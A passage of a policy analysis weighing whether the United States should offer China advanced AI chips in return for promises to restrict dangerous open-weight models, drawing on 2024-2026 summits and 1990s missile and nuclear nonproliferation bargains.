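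The evidence for a second reported result, an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, is even weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement, but BigGo Finance is an aggregator. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Bessent's reported remarks, and nobody has published a list of the guardrails. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

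It is also unclear whether the dialogue that both governments had scheduled for November took place. As of 17 November it was still due, and there seems to be no public record by early December of a session separate from the Shenzhen summit. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the White House may count the leaders' own conversation there as the dialogue. Officials may instead have met without announcing it, or delayed the meeting.

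### What the two governments say about linkage

Washington says publicly that safety talks and chip controls are separate matters. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. A government that sees the lead as a safety measure, as Bessent does, will not readily give up part of it in exchange for a safety agreement.

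The specialists who would keep chips out of the safety talks think chips would be a distraction early on, whereas Bessent treats them as too valuable to trade. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone even limits on model releases until the two sides have built a minimum of trust.

Beijing objects to American technology restrictions in general terms but has not publicly made AI talks depend on their removal. Foreign minister Wang Yi set no condition about chips when he said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

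China does tie AI to the wider relationship. In September, its foreign ministry called the dialogue integral to a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A diplomat could later use those words to argue that new chip restrictions are neither fair nor reciprocal, and so put the talks at risk. In Shenzhen, Xi's sharpest reported warning to Trump was that the United States must do the right thing on Taiwan to avoid serious trouble.

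### Do the controls prevent talks?

The table sets each meeting beside what was happening to the controls.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Chip controls around that time | Were chips part of the bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | In force, expanded seven months earlier | China complained about them |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control nuclear decisions | Extended the next month | No |
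| Busan, October 2025 | No safety promise | H200 sales agreed in December | A different export rule, for rare earths |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold talks | H200 available under licence | Reportedly not |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | No change announced at the summit | None announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human role in major military actions, by Bessent's account | Tightened that week | None announced |

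The export controls may explain the gap in talks after Geneva, but other events fit the timing at least as well. China complained about the controls, no second session followed for more than two years, and Beijing agreed to resume only after Washington had loosened its policy on the H200. But during the same period, a new American president took office and started a trade war. Mythos then alarmed Washington in April 2026, and Geopolitechs asked in the title of an earlier post whether that model was restarting the dialogue. Beijing was also discouraging purchases of the H200 in the same month that it agreed to talk, so permission to buy the chip can hardly have been why it agreed.

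The Shenzhen meeting is stronger evidence against the claim that controls damage talks, because Xi still met Trump the same week Washington tightened the rules. It is an imperfect test, since Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and had his own reasons to want it to go well. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as a chance for him to show that Beijing could keep engaging Washington while running a major regional gathering. Cancelling would have spoiled his own event, whereas Beijing could have dropped the lower-level dialogue with much less embarrassment. There is no public record of that session. If it emerges that China postponed it over the new chip rule, the claim that controls damage talks will have more support.

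Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution able to run such talks, which may also explain the thin results. An effective institution would need, among other things, experts who can evaluate models, authority over national security and access to the top leaders, and at present these are scattered. If that is right, loosening the chip controls would not by itself produce a serious agreement, because nobody on either side could negotiate and enforce one.

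A rough calculation shows how much the record can tell us. Suppose the controls block every agreement on AI, or only costly agreements, or none at all. Suppose also that the chance of a modest agreement at a given summit is 20 percent in the first case, 80 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third. These numbers are invented. Four summits produced a modest result while the controls were in force: Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The chance of four in a row is

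- 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 if the controls block everything
- 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if they block only costly agreements
- 0.9⁴ = 0.66 if they block nothing

The record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the controls block everything. It is about 400 times less likely if that claim is true than if the controls block nothing. The figure of 400 is too high because the four results are not independent. The Washington agreement carried out what the leaders had decided in Beijing. Counting only two independent results lowers the figure to about 20, which is still strong evidence. The record gives little reason to choose between the other two claims.

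The promises so far have been easy to make, because none requires a Chinese lab to withhold a model or an American lab to slow down. They resemble the earlier example in which China benefits from acting anyway, so the United States gains nothing by offering chips. Neither government has publicly tested whether Beijing would restrict its open-weight models without relief from chip controls.

The absence of an agreement requiring major concessions also does not show that Beijing is holding out for chips. Mallaby's plan would bind American companies too, and in the autumn of 2026 Trump spoke against new guardrails while Chinese officials called for common rules. Those calls are weak evidence of what Beijing would sign, because calling for rules is easy when the other side is refusing them. But an American president would have to want a safety agreement before offering chips for it, and Trump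 had given little sign that he did.

The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could include something firmer on AI. But they also have tariff cuts to finish, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see the new chip curbs as a test of that truce. If Washington loosens an export control in Miami, then judging by Busan, it is more likely to get concessions on rare earths or trade in return than a promise about dangerous models.

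## Has access to technology bought non-proliferation promises before?

Between 1988 and 2000, the United States repeatedly gave China access to American technology, or restored access it had cut off, in return for Chinese promises to restrict exports of missiles and nuclear equipment. These bargains are the closest precedent for a chips-for-safety deal. China already had nuclear weapons and missiles, just as it now has strong AI models, and Washington wanted it to stop passing dangerous technology to others.

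| Date | What the United States offered | What China promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Permission to launch American satellites | Restraint in selling medium-range missiles |
| 1991–92 | An end to sanctions on satellites and fast computers | To follow international guidelines on missile exports |
| 1994 | An end to a second round of sanctions | No exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km |
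| 1997–98 | Trade in nuclear reactors | No new nuclear cooperation with Iran |
| 2000 | A waiver of sanctions and renewed processing of satellite licences | No help with nuclear-capable missiles, and published export rules |

The political scientist Evan Medeiros interviewed officials in both countries about these negotiations. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, concludes that American incentives and penalties changed Chinese behaviour, much more on nuclear exports than on missiles. His later book also gives American diplomacy a significant and lasting role, according to Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*.

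### Promises about missiles

In March 1988, American officials discovered that China had secretly sold about 30 medium-range ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci later went to Beijing and came back with a vague assurance of restraint. In exchange, the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites, hoping that income from launches would replace income from missile sales.

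Medeiros reports that the Chinese army's trading company made close to $3 billion from the Saudi sale, while a satellite launch earned between $15 million and $30 million. China would have needed 100 to 200 launches to earn as much.

China's assurance didn't define "medium-range", and Chinese companies were already marketing two shorter-range missiles, the M-9 and the M-11. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions because Chinese companies had supplied M-11 technology to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked exports of fast computers and of satellites for launch in China. That November, Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing and obtained China's promise to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. The sanctions ended in March 1992, according to *China* (Kan 2003), a chronology for the US Congress.

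Baker told Congress that the promise covered both the M-9 and M-11 missiles. Years later, he told Medeiros that it had clearly covered the M-9 but probably not the M-11. In November 1992, China apparently delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, thinks China had probably planned the delivery before the United States agreed that September to sell 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, although the timing could make it look like retaliation.

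The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese defence companies in August 1993. It lifted them in November 1994, a month after China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The phrase "inherently capable" addressed a dispute over China's M-11 missile, which had an advertised range of 290 km with an 800 kg load. China had argued that this range was below the limit, and the Americans replied that the same missile would fly more than 300 km with a lighter load.

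American companies had also wanted the sanctions lifted. The head of Hughes, a satellite maker, lobbied for more exports to China. In July 1994, while the sanctions were still in force, President Clinton waived a separate set of restrictions, imposed after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, for another satellite project. Beijing could see that keeping the sanctions also hurt the United States, which weakened the American bargaining position.

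China kept these promises only in part. According to Medeiros, it moved from selling complete missiles to selling parts, materials and production technology, and it sold to fewer countries, mainly Iran and Pakistan. But American intelligence judged that in the second half of 1996 China was the most significant supplier of goods and technology for weapons of mass destruction. Some of this trade may not have broken the exact terms of its promises. A Senate committee reported that the State Department believed China had accepted the regime's guidelines but not its annex, which lists the parts and materials to control.

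China also had reasons to make the 1991 promise that were unrelated to satellites or computers. It was isolated after the Tiananmen crackdown, and Deng Xiaoping wanted to repair relations with Washington so that he could restart his economic reforms. Baker's visit was the first public visit by a senior American official since the crackdown. Medeiros thinks the sanctions played a critical part, but China already badly wanted an agreement.

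### The promise about Iran

In 1985, the United States and China signed an agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China. Congress required the president to certify China's record on nuclear exports before the agreement could take effect, and added another condition after Tiananmen. Washington therefore had a reward it could withhold for more than 12 years.

China met many American demands in 1996 and 1997. It promised not to assist nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not check, issued export rules and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of countries that keeps a common list of controlled nuclear exports. The hardest demand was to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, because China considered that cooperation legal and legitimate. At the summit between Clinton and Jiang Zemin in October 1997, China agreed in writing not to begin new nuclear projects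 in Iran. It cancelled the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant, and kept only two small projects that did not worry the United States.

President Clinton then sent Congress the certifications with his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (1998), and the agreement took effect that March. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, told Congress in the *Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China* (1998) that the United States could refuse new licences and revoke old ones if China broke its promises.

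China kept its promise about Iran better than its promises about missiles. Medeiros found that the CIA's regular reports confirmed China's compliance from 1997 to 2001. The promise stopped further help, but Iran later built a conversion plant at Isfahan on its own, using Chinese designs it already had.

The record on Pakistan is worse. Kan quotes reports in which American intelligence agencies could not rule out continued contact between Chinese organisations and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. China also supplied Pakistan with more civilian reactors after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's rules normally forbid such sales, but China argued that earlier contracts exempted them.

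China does not seem to have made its non-proliferation promises in order to get American reactors. It was scaling back its plans for nuclear power and had already bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia. By 2002 it had bought none from the United States, and Westinghouse did not win an order for four until December 2006. Medeiros argues that Jiang made the concessions mainly to secure a successful summit, on the first state visit by a Chinese leader since 1985. His evidence includes interviews with Chinese diplomats, who might emphasise diplomacy, but the lack of orders supports their account. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, another congressional report, also connects the main steps in the agreement's history with presidential summits.

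The bargain was also fairly narrow. In Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on Nuclear Cooperation (Excerpts)*, an American official explained that the law made certification depend on China's nuclear record. Washington could therefore go ahead even though it had penalised seven Chinese companies and individuals in May 1997 for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme.

### The pledge of November 2000

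The Clinton administration tried to repeat this success with missiles. A White House memo from March 1998 proposed offering China more satellite launches, a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen restrictions on satellites and support for membership of the missile regime in return for effective export controls. China said only that it was "actively studying" membership. Beijing also reportedly offered to stop missile sales to Iran if Washington promised not to sell missile defences to Taiwan, but the two sides reached no agreement.

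In November 2000, China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of the exports it would control. The United States waived sanctions for past Chinese sales to Pakistan and Iran. It also agreed to resume processing satellite licences, though not necessarily to approve them.

The deal was in trouble within a year. Washington complained that China was still supplying missile technology, and in September 2001 it imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for sales to Pakistan. The sanctions effectively stopped satellite exports to China. One dispute was over whether China could still fulfil contracts signed before the pledge. China thought it could, but the pledge did not say so, and the Bush administration wanted those deliveries to end.

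China published the export rules in August 2002, 21 months after promising to do so "as soon as possible" and two months before Jiang visited President George W. Bush in Texas. Washington kept the sanctions because it doubted that China would enforce the rules. By 2006, some sanctioned Chinese companies were asking for American training in export controls, which Kan takes as evidence that the sanctions had worked. But in 2011, Norinco, a state arms company that had set up a compliance programme, and two other companies tried to sell weapons to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya despite a United Nations embargo.

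### Why the nuclear promises held better

Medeiros gives three reasons besides American pressure. Chinese officials had come to accept that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China, whereas many regarded the missile rules as unfair. The government also had better control over nuclear exports than over missile exports. Several missile companies competed for customers, and relatives of senior leaders ran some of the arms exporters. Finally, Beijing's other foreign-policy aims, such as supporting Pakistan, sometimes mattered more than pleasing Washington.

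Beijing would probably find a promise about open-weight models easier to enforce than the missile promises, since Chinese AI companies depend on the government's goodwill and publish their models openly. It is much less certain that Chinese officials now see open-weight releases as a danger to China. If they do, American chips may add little incentive. Otherwise, the promise may be as fragile as the missile ones.

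The bargains made missile exports part of the wider relationship between Washington and Beijing, with the lasting side effect that Beijing began to treat its promises as conditional on that relationship, especially on American arms sales to Taiwan. Medeiros writes that China sometimes exported forbidden missile items to signal its anger at American policies. If China made a promise in exchange for chips, it might similarly break that promise during a quarrel over Taiwan, even if Washington had delivered every chip.

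### When the reward helps build the weapon

Satellite launches were an awkward reward because space rockets and long-range missiles are so similar. China had developed its Long March rockets from its ballistic missiles. Kan reproduces a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology, in which six were the same for both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

Chinese rockets exploded in 1992, 1995 and 1996, each time destroying an American-made satellite. Insurers wanted foreign experts to review the Chinese investigation of the 1996 explosion. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes took part, and their findings reached China without US government approval. Loral denied telling China how to fix its rockets, but later settled the case for $20 million. Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million over the 1996 failure and an earlier one.

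Officials disagreed about the damage. A congressional committee concluded in 1998 that China's acquisitions of American technology, including help connected with satellite launches, had harmed national security. The admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific said the help had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". China reported 27 consecutive successful launches between October 1996 and the end of 2002. American advice may have contributed to that record, but China's own engineers were also learning from the earlier failures.

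In 1999, Congress moved control of satellite licences from the Commerce Department back to the State Department and demanded detailed justifications for new waivers, so later presidents could not offer launches as freely. If Chinese labs used chips from a safety deal to build a model for military hacking, Congress might react in the same way and block the shipments Washington had promised.

### The bargain of 1968

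Mallaby's model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, including China, could keep their arsenals. Those that joined promised not to help others build nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections, and the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology.

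Mallaby says this bargain "worked not badly". Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The treaty isn't the only reason, since countries such as West Germany and Japan also had American protection. It also didn't stop Iraq from running a secret weapons programme while it was a member, or North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006, three years after announcing its withdrawal.

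Mallaby answers people who say China can't be trusted by arguing that the United States also made agreements with the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev, who had put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had lost power by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, but his government did sign the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

McGuire points out that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. In the meantime, according to Medeiros, China gave direct and extensive help to Pakistan's weapons programme. This history supports McGuire's doubts about relying on Beijing, but it also shows how much damage one major supplier can do from outside an agreement. Mallaby's plan would avoid that problem by starting with China.

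The treaty is a poor match for the chips-for-safety deal because it offers technology to countries that give up the dangerous version. China would keep its powerful AI and receive chips in return for not spreading its models. That is much closer to what it did in 1997, when it gained access to American reactors and stopped selling its own to Iran. The treaty is a better match for the second stage of Mallaby's plan, in which other countries get AI if they agree not to release dangerous models.

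### Goldsmith's objection

The division between civilian and military nuclear technology is less neat than Goldsmith assumes in the objection Mallaby relayed to The Wire China. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to under 5 percent for an ordinary power station or to about 90 percent for a bomb, and a reactor produces plutonium as it runs.

Inspectors do this by tracking material. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any removal. They treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. A country can run a large civilian programme as long as its material is accounted for.

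AI chips are a little like uranium because they are scarce physical objects that people can count. But Mallaby wants China to restrict model weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost. Counting chips could help show who is able to train a dangerous model, but not where a finished model had gone.

The quarrel over the M-11 is a better guide to the problem Goldsmith describes. A space rocket and a missile are hard to tell apart, so the two governments tried to regulate what a missile could do, and then argued for years about how to measure it. An AI agreement could have the same difficulty. China might test a model with its safeguards on, find that it refuses to help with a biological weapon, and approve its release. Someone could then remove the safeguards and get that help from the model.

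The phrase "inherently capable" suggests a way round this. Officials could test what a model can do after skilled people have removed its safeguards and given it extra training, just as the 1994 text took into account how far a missile could fly with a lighter load. The two governments would still have to agree on how hard the testers should try. Negotiators could also specify the limit before any chips changed hands, instead of after the first dispute.

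### Two cases from the Cold War

The Jackson-Vanik amendment to the US Trade Act of 1974 shows how linkage can backfire. It denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, and was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union's treatment of Jews who wanted to leave. The Soviet government had quietly let more people go while it negotiated for better trade, but it became much less willing to do so once Congress made the demand public and wrote it into law. Congress also put a low limit on government-backed loans to the Soviet Union, which reduced the reward for complying when complying had become politically harder.

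In January 1975, the month the law took effect, Moscow rejected the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It then passed 51,000 in 1979, when the law was still in force and the two countries were completing an arms-control treaty, so emigration seems to have depended on the whole relationship as well as on the law. Beijing might likewise reject a chips deal if Congress set public conditions that China's leaders would find humiliating.

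The locks on nuclear weapons that McGuire mentioned to Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast are an example of safety cooperation with nothing given in exchange. The United States made the idea public in December 1962, when Pentagon official John McNaughton described such locks in a speech. McGuire's account implies that the two countries worked together on the technology. The speech falls well short of showing that, but it did let Moscow learn about the idea without a negotiation.

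Neither side needed a reward, because each was safer if the other's weapons were harder to steal or misuse. Some AI measures are similar. For example, both countries would benefit if American labs told Chinese labs how to protect model weights from theft. Withholding an open-weight model is different, because a Chinese company that does so would lose users and influence abroad. The locks are therefore a good precedent for exchanging safety methods, but a weak one for expecting Beijing to restrict its models without getting something in return.

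### How chips differ from satellites and reactors

The Chinese cases show that access to technology can help secure a promise, particularly when the promise is narrow and written down and Chinese leaders want better relations anyway. They give little support to the idea that technology is enough by itself. China made its biggest concession, a promise on Iran, in return for reactors it hardly wanted. Beijing's lack of interest in the H200 may therefore be less of an obstacle than it seems, if a chips deal also gave Xi a diplomatic success. But then the summit would be Beijing's main reason to agree, and Washington might be able to offer something less dangerous than chips.

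The United States would give up more by letting China have advanced chips than it did with the earlier rewards. American-made satellites launched from China usually belonged to foreign or international customers, and China's rocket company received a fee. Power reactors do little to help China compete with the American military. Advanced chips could improve Chinese weapons, intelligence and AI research, and the help would be deliberate, whereas the help with rockets was supposedly accidental.

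Chips are also harder to withhold after they are sold. Each satellite launch needed a new licence, and a reactor needs fuel and spare parts for decades, but a chip needs little further support from its maker. Rented compute would be more like the satellite launches, because the provider could cut off access later.

The most troubling difference is that a partly kept promise would be worth less for AI than it was for missiles. When China went from selling whole missiles to many countries to selling parts to a few, the world became somewhat safer, because each buyer still had to build a missile. If Chinese labs withheld nine dangerous models and published a tenth, criminals and terrorists anywhere could download it. The level of compliance that would have been a modest success for missiles in the 1990s could leave the United States with almost nothing in return for its chips.

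## Why do critics reject offering chips for safety promises?

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that any chips-for-safety deal "ought to be rejected in 2026, just as it was rejected in 2024". He still wanted the two governments to start discussing how to test models for the most extreme risks, and thought 2026 was a much better time for this than 2024. But he gives little argument against the trade itself, so the reasons have to come from other critics.

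Critics argue that the chips would make Chinese AI more dangerous, that Beijing would not keep its promises, that it would restrict dangerous models even without getting chips in return, and that bargaining over chips would spoil the safety talks. The second and third arguments are in some tension, since a government with its own reasons to restrict a model has less reason to break a promise to restrict it.

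### Would the chips make the danger worse?

McGuire argued on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that more chips would improve Chinese companies' AI models, because those companies are short of compute. Many of those models would be open-weight, so Washington would be helping to build what it wanted to stop. McGuire also noted that the United States and the Soviet Union never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programmes.

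The Chinese military would benefit too. McGuire expects AI to run wartime logistics, pilot autonomous weapons and make better battlefield decisions than human commanders. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) considers the looser approach to AI chips the most worrying part of the Trump administration's technology policy. He thinks the policy may give up a long-term advantage for short-term stability.

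American labs want the same chips. McGuire said that every American AI company says it needs compute most, and that AI chips use so much of the world's memory supply that phones, televisions and computers have become more expensive. Selling a chip to China may therefore leave an American lab with less compute, even if the Chinese buyer does nothing harmful with it.

Mallaby's plan addresses the risk from open weights, because China's promise would cover their release. A stronger Chinese model would be much less useful to a terrorist if its weights stayed closed. Washington could also limit the number of chips sold to China, as in the AI Frontiers proposal to keep America ahead in total compute.

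A sale that is small by American standards can still be large by Chinese ones. McGuire estimates that China makes about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms, and he thinks that H200 sales could add about as much as China can make in a year. Such a sale would reduce the American advantage in new compute from about 50 to 1 to about 25 to 1. That is still enormous, but China's supply would have doubled. (The real increase would be smaller, because Chinese labs also rent and smuggle chips.)

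In the earlier illustration of the compute race, a Chinese lab's effective compute grew sixfold a year. If its compute doubled once and then grew at the same rate as before, it would reach every later level of ability sooner by

log 2 / log 6 = 0.39 years, or nearly five months

Whether that matters for terrorism depends on how likely China is to break its promise. Suppose that without a deal, a Chinese lab would publish a dangerous model 12 months before Western defenders could fix the flaws it could exploit. The world would be exposed for those 12 months. If China takes the chips and publishes anyway, the model comes out five months earlier and the exposure lasts 17 months. If China keeps its promise, there is no exposure. If the probability that China cheats is b, the average exposure is 17b months, which is less than 12 if b is below about 71 percent.

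So if terrorism were the only concern, the trade could be worth making even with a government that would probably cheat. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the chips speeding up the model by only a few months. McGuire said it was possible that by 2027 or 2028 China would not have enough compute for a frontier training run unless the United States supplied a lot of it. In that case, the sale could determine whether the dangerous Chinese model exists. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three months behind in December 2026, so there is little sign of such a shortage so far.

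A shortage of chips may even encourage open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users and train their next models at the same time. Publishing the weights lets customers run a model on their own hardware. With more chips, a Chinese company could more easily keep a model closed and sell access to it. But open release would still have the other benefits Webster lists, such as attracting investors and staff and putting Chinese technology into workflows around the world.

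These points don't address the military objection. China's military would benefit from the chips even if Beijing kept every promise in the deal, and limiting the quantity would only reduce that benefit. The critics are right that supplying the chips is itself dangerous, but their claim that it must increase the danger from terrorists is weaker.

### Would Beijing keep its word?

McGuire writes that leading strategists in the Chinese military describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. These strategists also believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way.

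This is better evidence that China would refuse to sign an agreement than that it would sign one and cheat. A government that thinks arms control is a trick by the stronger side will want something concrete in return, such as chips. The word "struggle" is also weak evidence by itself, because the Communist Party uses it for almost any difficult task.

McGuire's claim that China has a poor record of keeping arms-control commitments is more directly relevant. He names no broken commitment in the article, but China's missile promises of the 1990s offer some support for the claim. China largely kept its promise to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, which is evidence against the claim.

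McGuire also infers from the 2024 Geneva talks, where Chinese diplomats complained about the chip controls, that Beijing treats safety dialogues as a way to get technology. That may be right, but it is little evidence of whether Beijing would keep a promise after getting the technology. It could even help Mallaby's case, since a government that keeps asking for chips might be willing to make concessions to get them. Singer describes the meeting much as McGuire does, but concludes only that the two sides had expected different conversations.

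McGuire also argues that Chinese leaders have had no scare comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of that crisis, American and Soviet leaders had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Mallaby accepts much of this. He told The Wire China that people in China probably associate catastrophe with politics, as in the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, and technology with economic success. But he also mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which dates from 1956. The two superpowers cooperated on that part of non-proliferation six years before the crisis, so a shared scare may help but may not be necessary.

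The main weakness in McGuire's argument is that much of it concerns a different deal from the one Mallaby proposes. McGuire says China is very unlikely to accept measures that constrain its ability to close the gap with the United States. A pacing deal would impose such a constraint, but Mallaby's would not. Beijing would still lose something by keeping dangerous models closed, but much less than if it had to stop catching up.

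Distrust of Beijing would be a practical obstacle to a deal even if it were mistaken. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. But James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, was willing to consider them. All three were discussing only talks, and selling China advanced chips would require much more trust.

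### How worried is China about dangerous AI?

Mallaby's evidence that people in China care about AI safety comes from a tour for his book about Demis Hassabis. His Chinese publisher took him to meet AI academics and technology companies, who are not a representative sample of the Chinese state. He did meet one person closer to power, a university president who was in Beijing with a group of AI experts advising the annual session of parliament. Mallaby admits that his 30 or so conversations were not an exhaustive survey, and his translator doubted that the Party shared the concern. Still, these conversations undermine the claim, which he says is common in Washington, that nobody in China takes AI safety seriously.

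Singer also cites more technical evidence. Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to what his own company had found. This shows that Chinese researchers are looking for the dangers and can find them, but not that officials would block a profitable release because of a bad test result.

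Official Chinese statements support both openness and controls on AI risk. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", and some observers concluded that Beijing had decided in favour of open models. Webster disagrees, noting that Xi also asked for greater awareness of risk and closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI likewise gives equal weight to development and security. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

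Chinese rules have begun to mention the same threats that worry Mallaby. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks, and a national framework from September 2025 lists AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a danger. The most specific evidence is a draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026. It proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts (商务部, 2026).

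The technologies it would ban from export include the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code. In remarks published by Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson said such code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger China and humanity if "non-state actors" got hold of it. This is very close to Mallaby's own argument. The spokesperson added that China wanted to work with other countries, on the basis of mutual respect and equality, against the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control over it.

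McGuire says that fear of falling behind drives Beijing's priorities, rather than fear of non-state actors. Given these documents, that goes too far if he means the second fear hardly counts. But China could worry about a danger and still break a promise to a rival, so the documents are better evidence of what it might do for its own sake than of whether it would keep an agreement.

### Why pay for something China already wants?

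McGuire says all governments share an interest in stopping dangerous models. If that interest is enough to make Beijing act, the United States would be giving away chips for nothing. When The Wire China's interviewer pressed this point, Mallaby replied that Beijing might restrict a model at home and still let open versions go abroad.

The October draft gives him some support. Its list of restricted technologies, which need a licence for export, includes the use of AI to find flaws in software, the ability that made Mythos so alarming. According to Xinhua, the rules would cover a company that installs restricted AI on a customer's servers abroad. But a company that released its technology as open source would get a licence automatically, almost as soon as it applied, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The automatic licences presumably would not cover anything on the banned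 list, but the ministry did not explain how it would treat a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code.

Exporters must register while the draft is pending. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster made the announcement. The account said that AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

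The draft is stricter about a paying customer's server than about weights that anyone can download, so it is unlikely to be aimed mainly at terrorists. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as a way to keep control of tools that matter in the competition with Washington, which fits its details better. Beijing has considered going further. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new limits on exports, and that concern about American models such as Mythos had made them more protective of Chinese AI.

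But the draft may be weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a truly dangerous model. Webster reasons that because the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, it must have considered the risk acceptable. The government may have been right, since Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin in the hacking tests. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could well change officials' minds. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would, because Beijing already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware.

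Mallaby's scenario also works less well for open weights than for other exports. A hacker abroad could use published weights to attack a Chinese bank, and domestic surveillance would do little to prevent it. Beijing therefore has a strong reason to keep the most dangerous models closed everywhere. Self-interest is least likely to stop it from releasing moderately dangerous models, which could cripple a hospital in Ohio but which Chinese officials think their own networks can withstand. Offering chips might matter most for these models, by giving China a reason to hold them back.

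This makes the trade less attractive but not worthless. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that China would cheat. The deal would cut the average exposure by about seven months, from 12 to about five. Suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that Beijing would have kept the model closed for its own reasons. In those cases the deal changes nothing, so the average reduction falls to about three and a half months, while the Chinese military still gets the same number of chips.

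Washington could also try to change Beijing's view of its own interests, which would mean giving up less than offering a reward. If Chinese officials underestimate what a model can do, test results might persuade them to restrict it. Another possible reward is early access to American models for finding flaws in Chinese software, but American companies have so far refused to provide it. According to Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander's Brookings commentary, Anthropic used Mythos to help about 150 organisations in 15 countries strengthen their defences, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander think offering such access is too toxic in American politics even to go on the agenda.

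### Would a price on safety spoil the talks?

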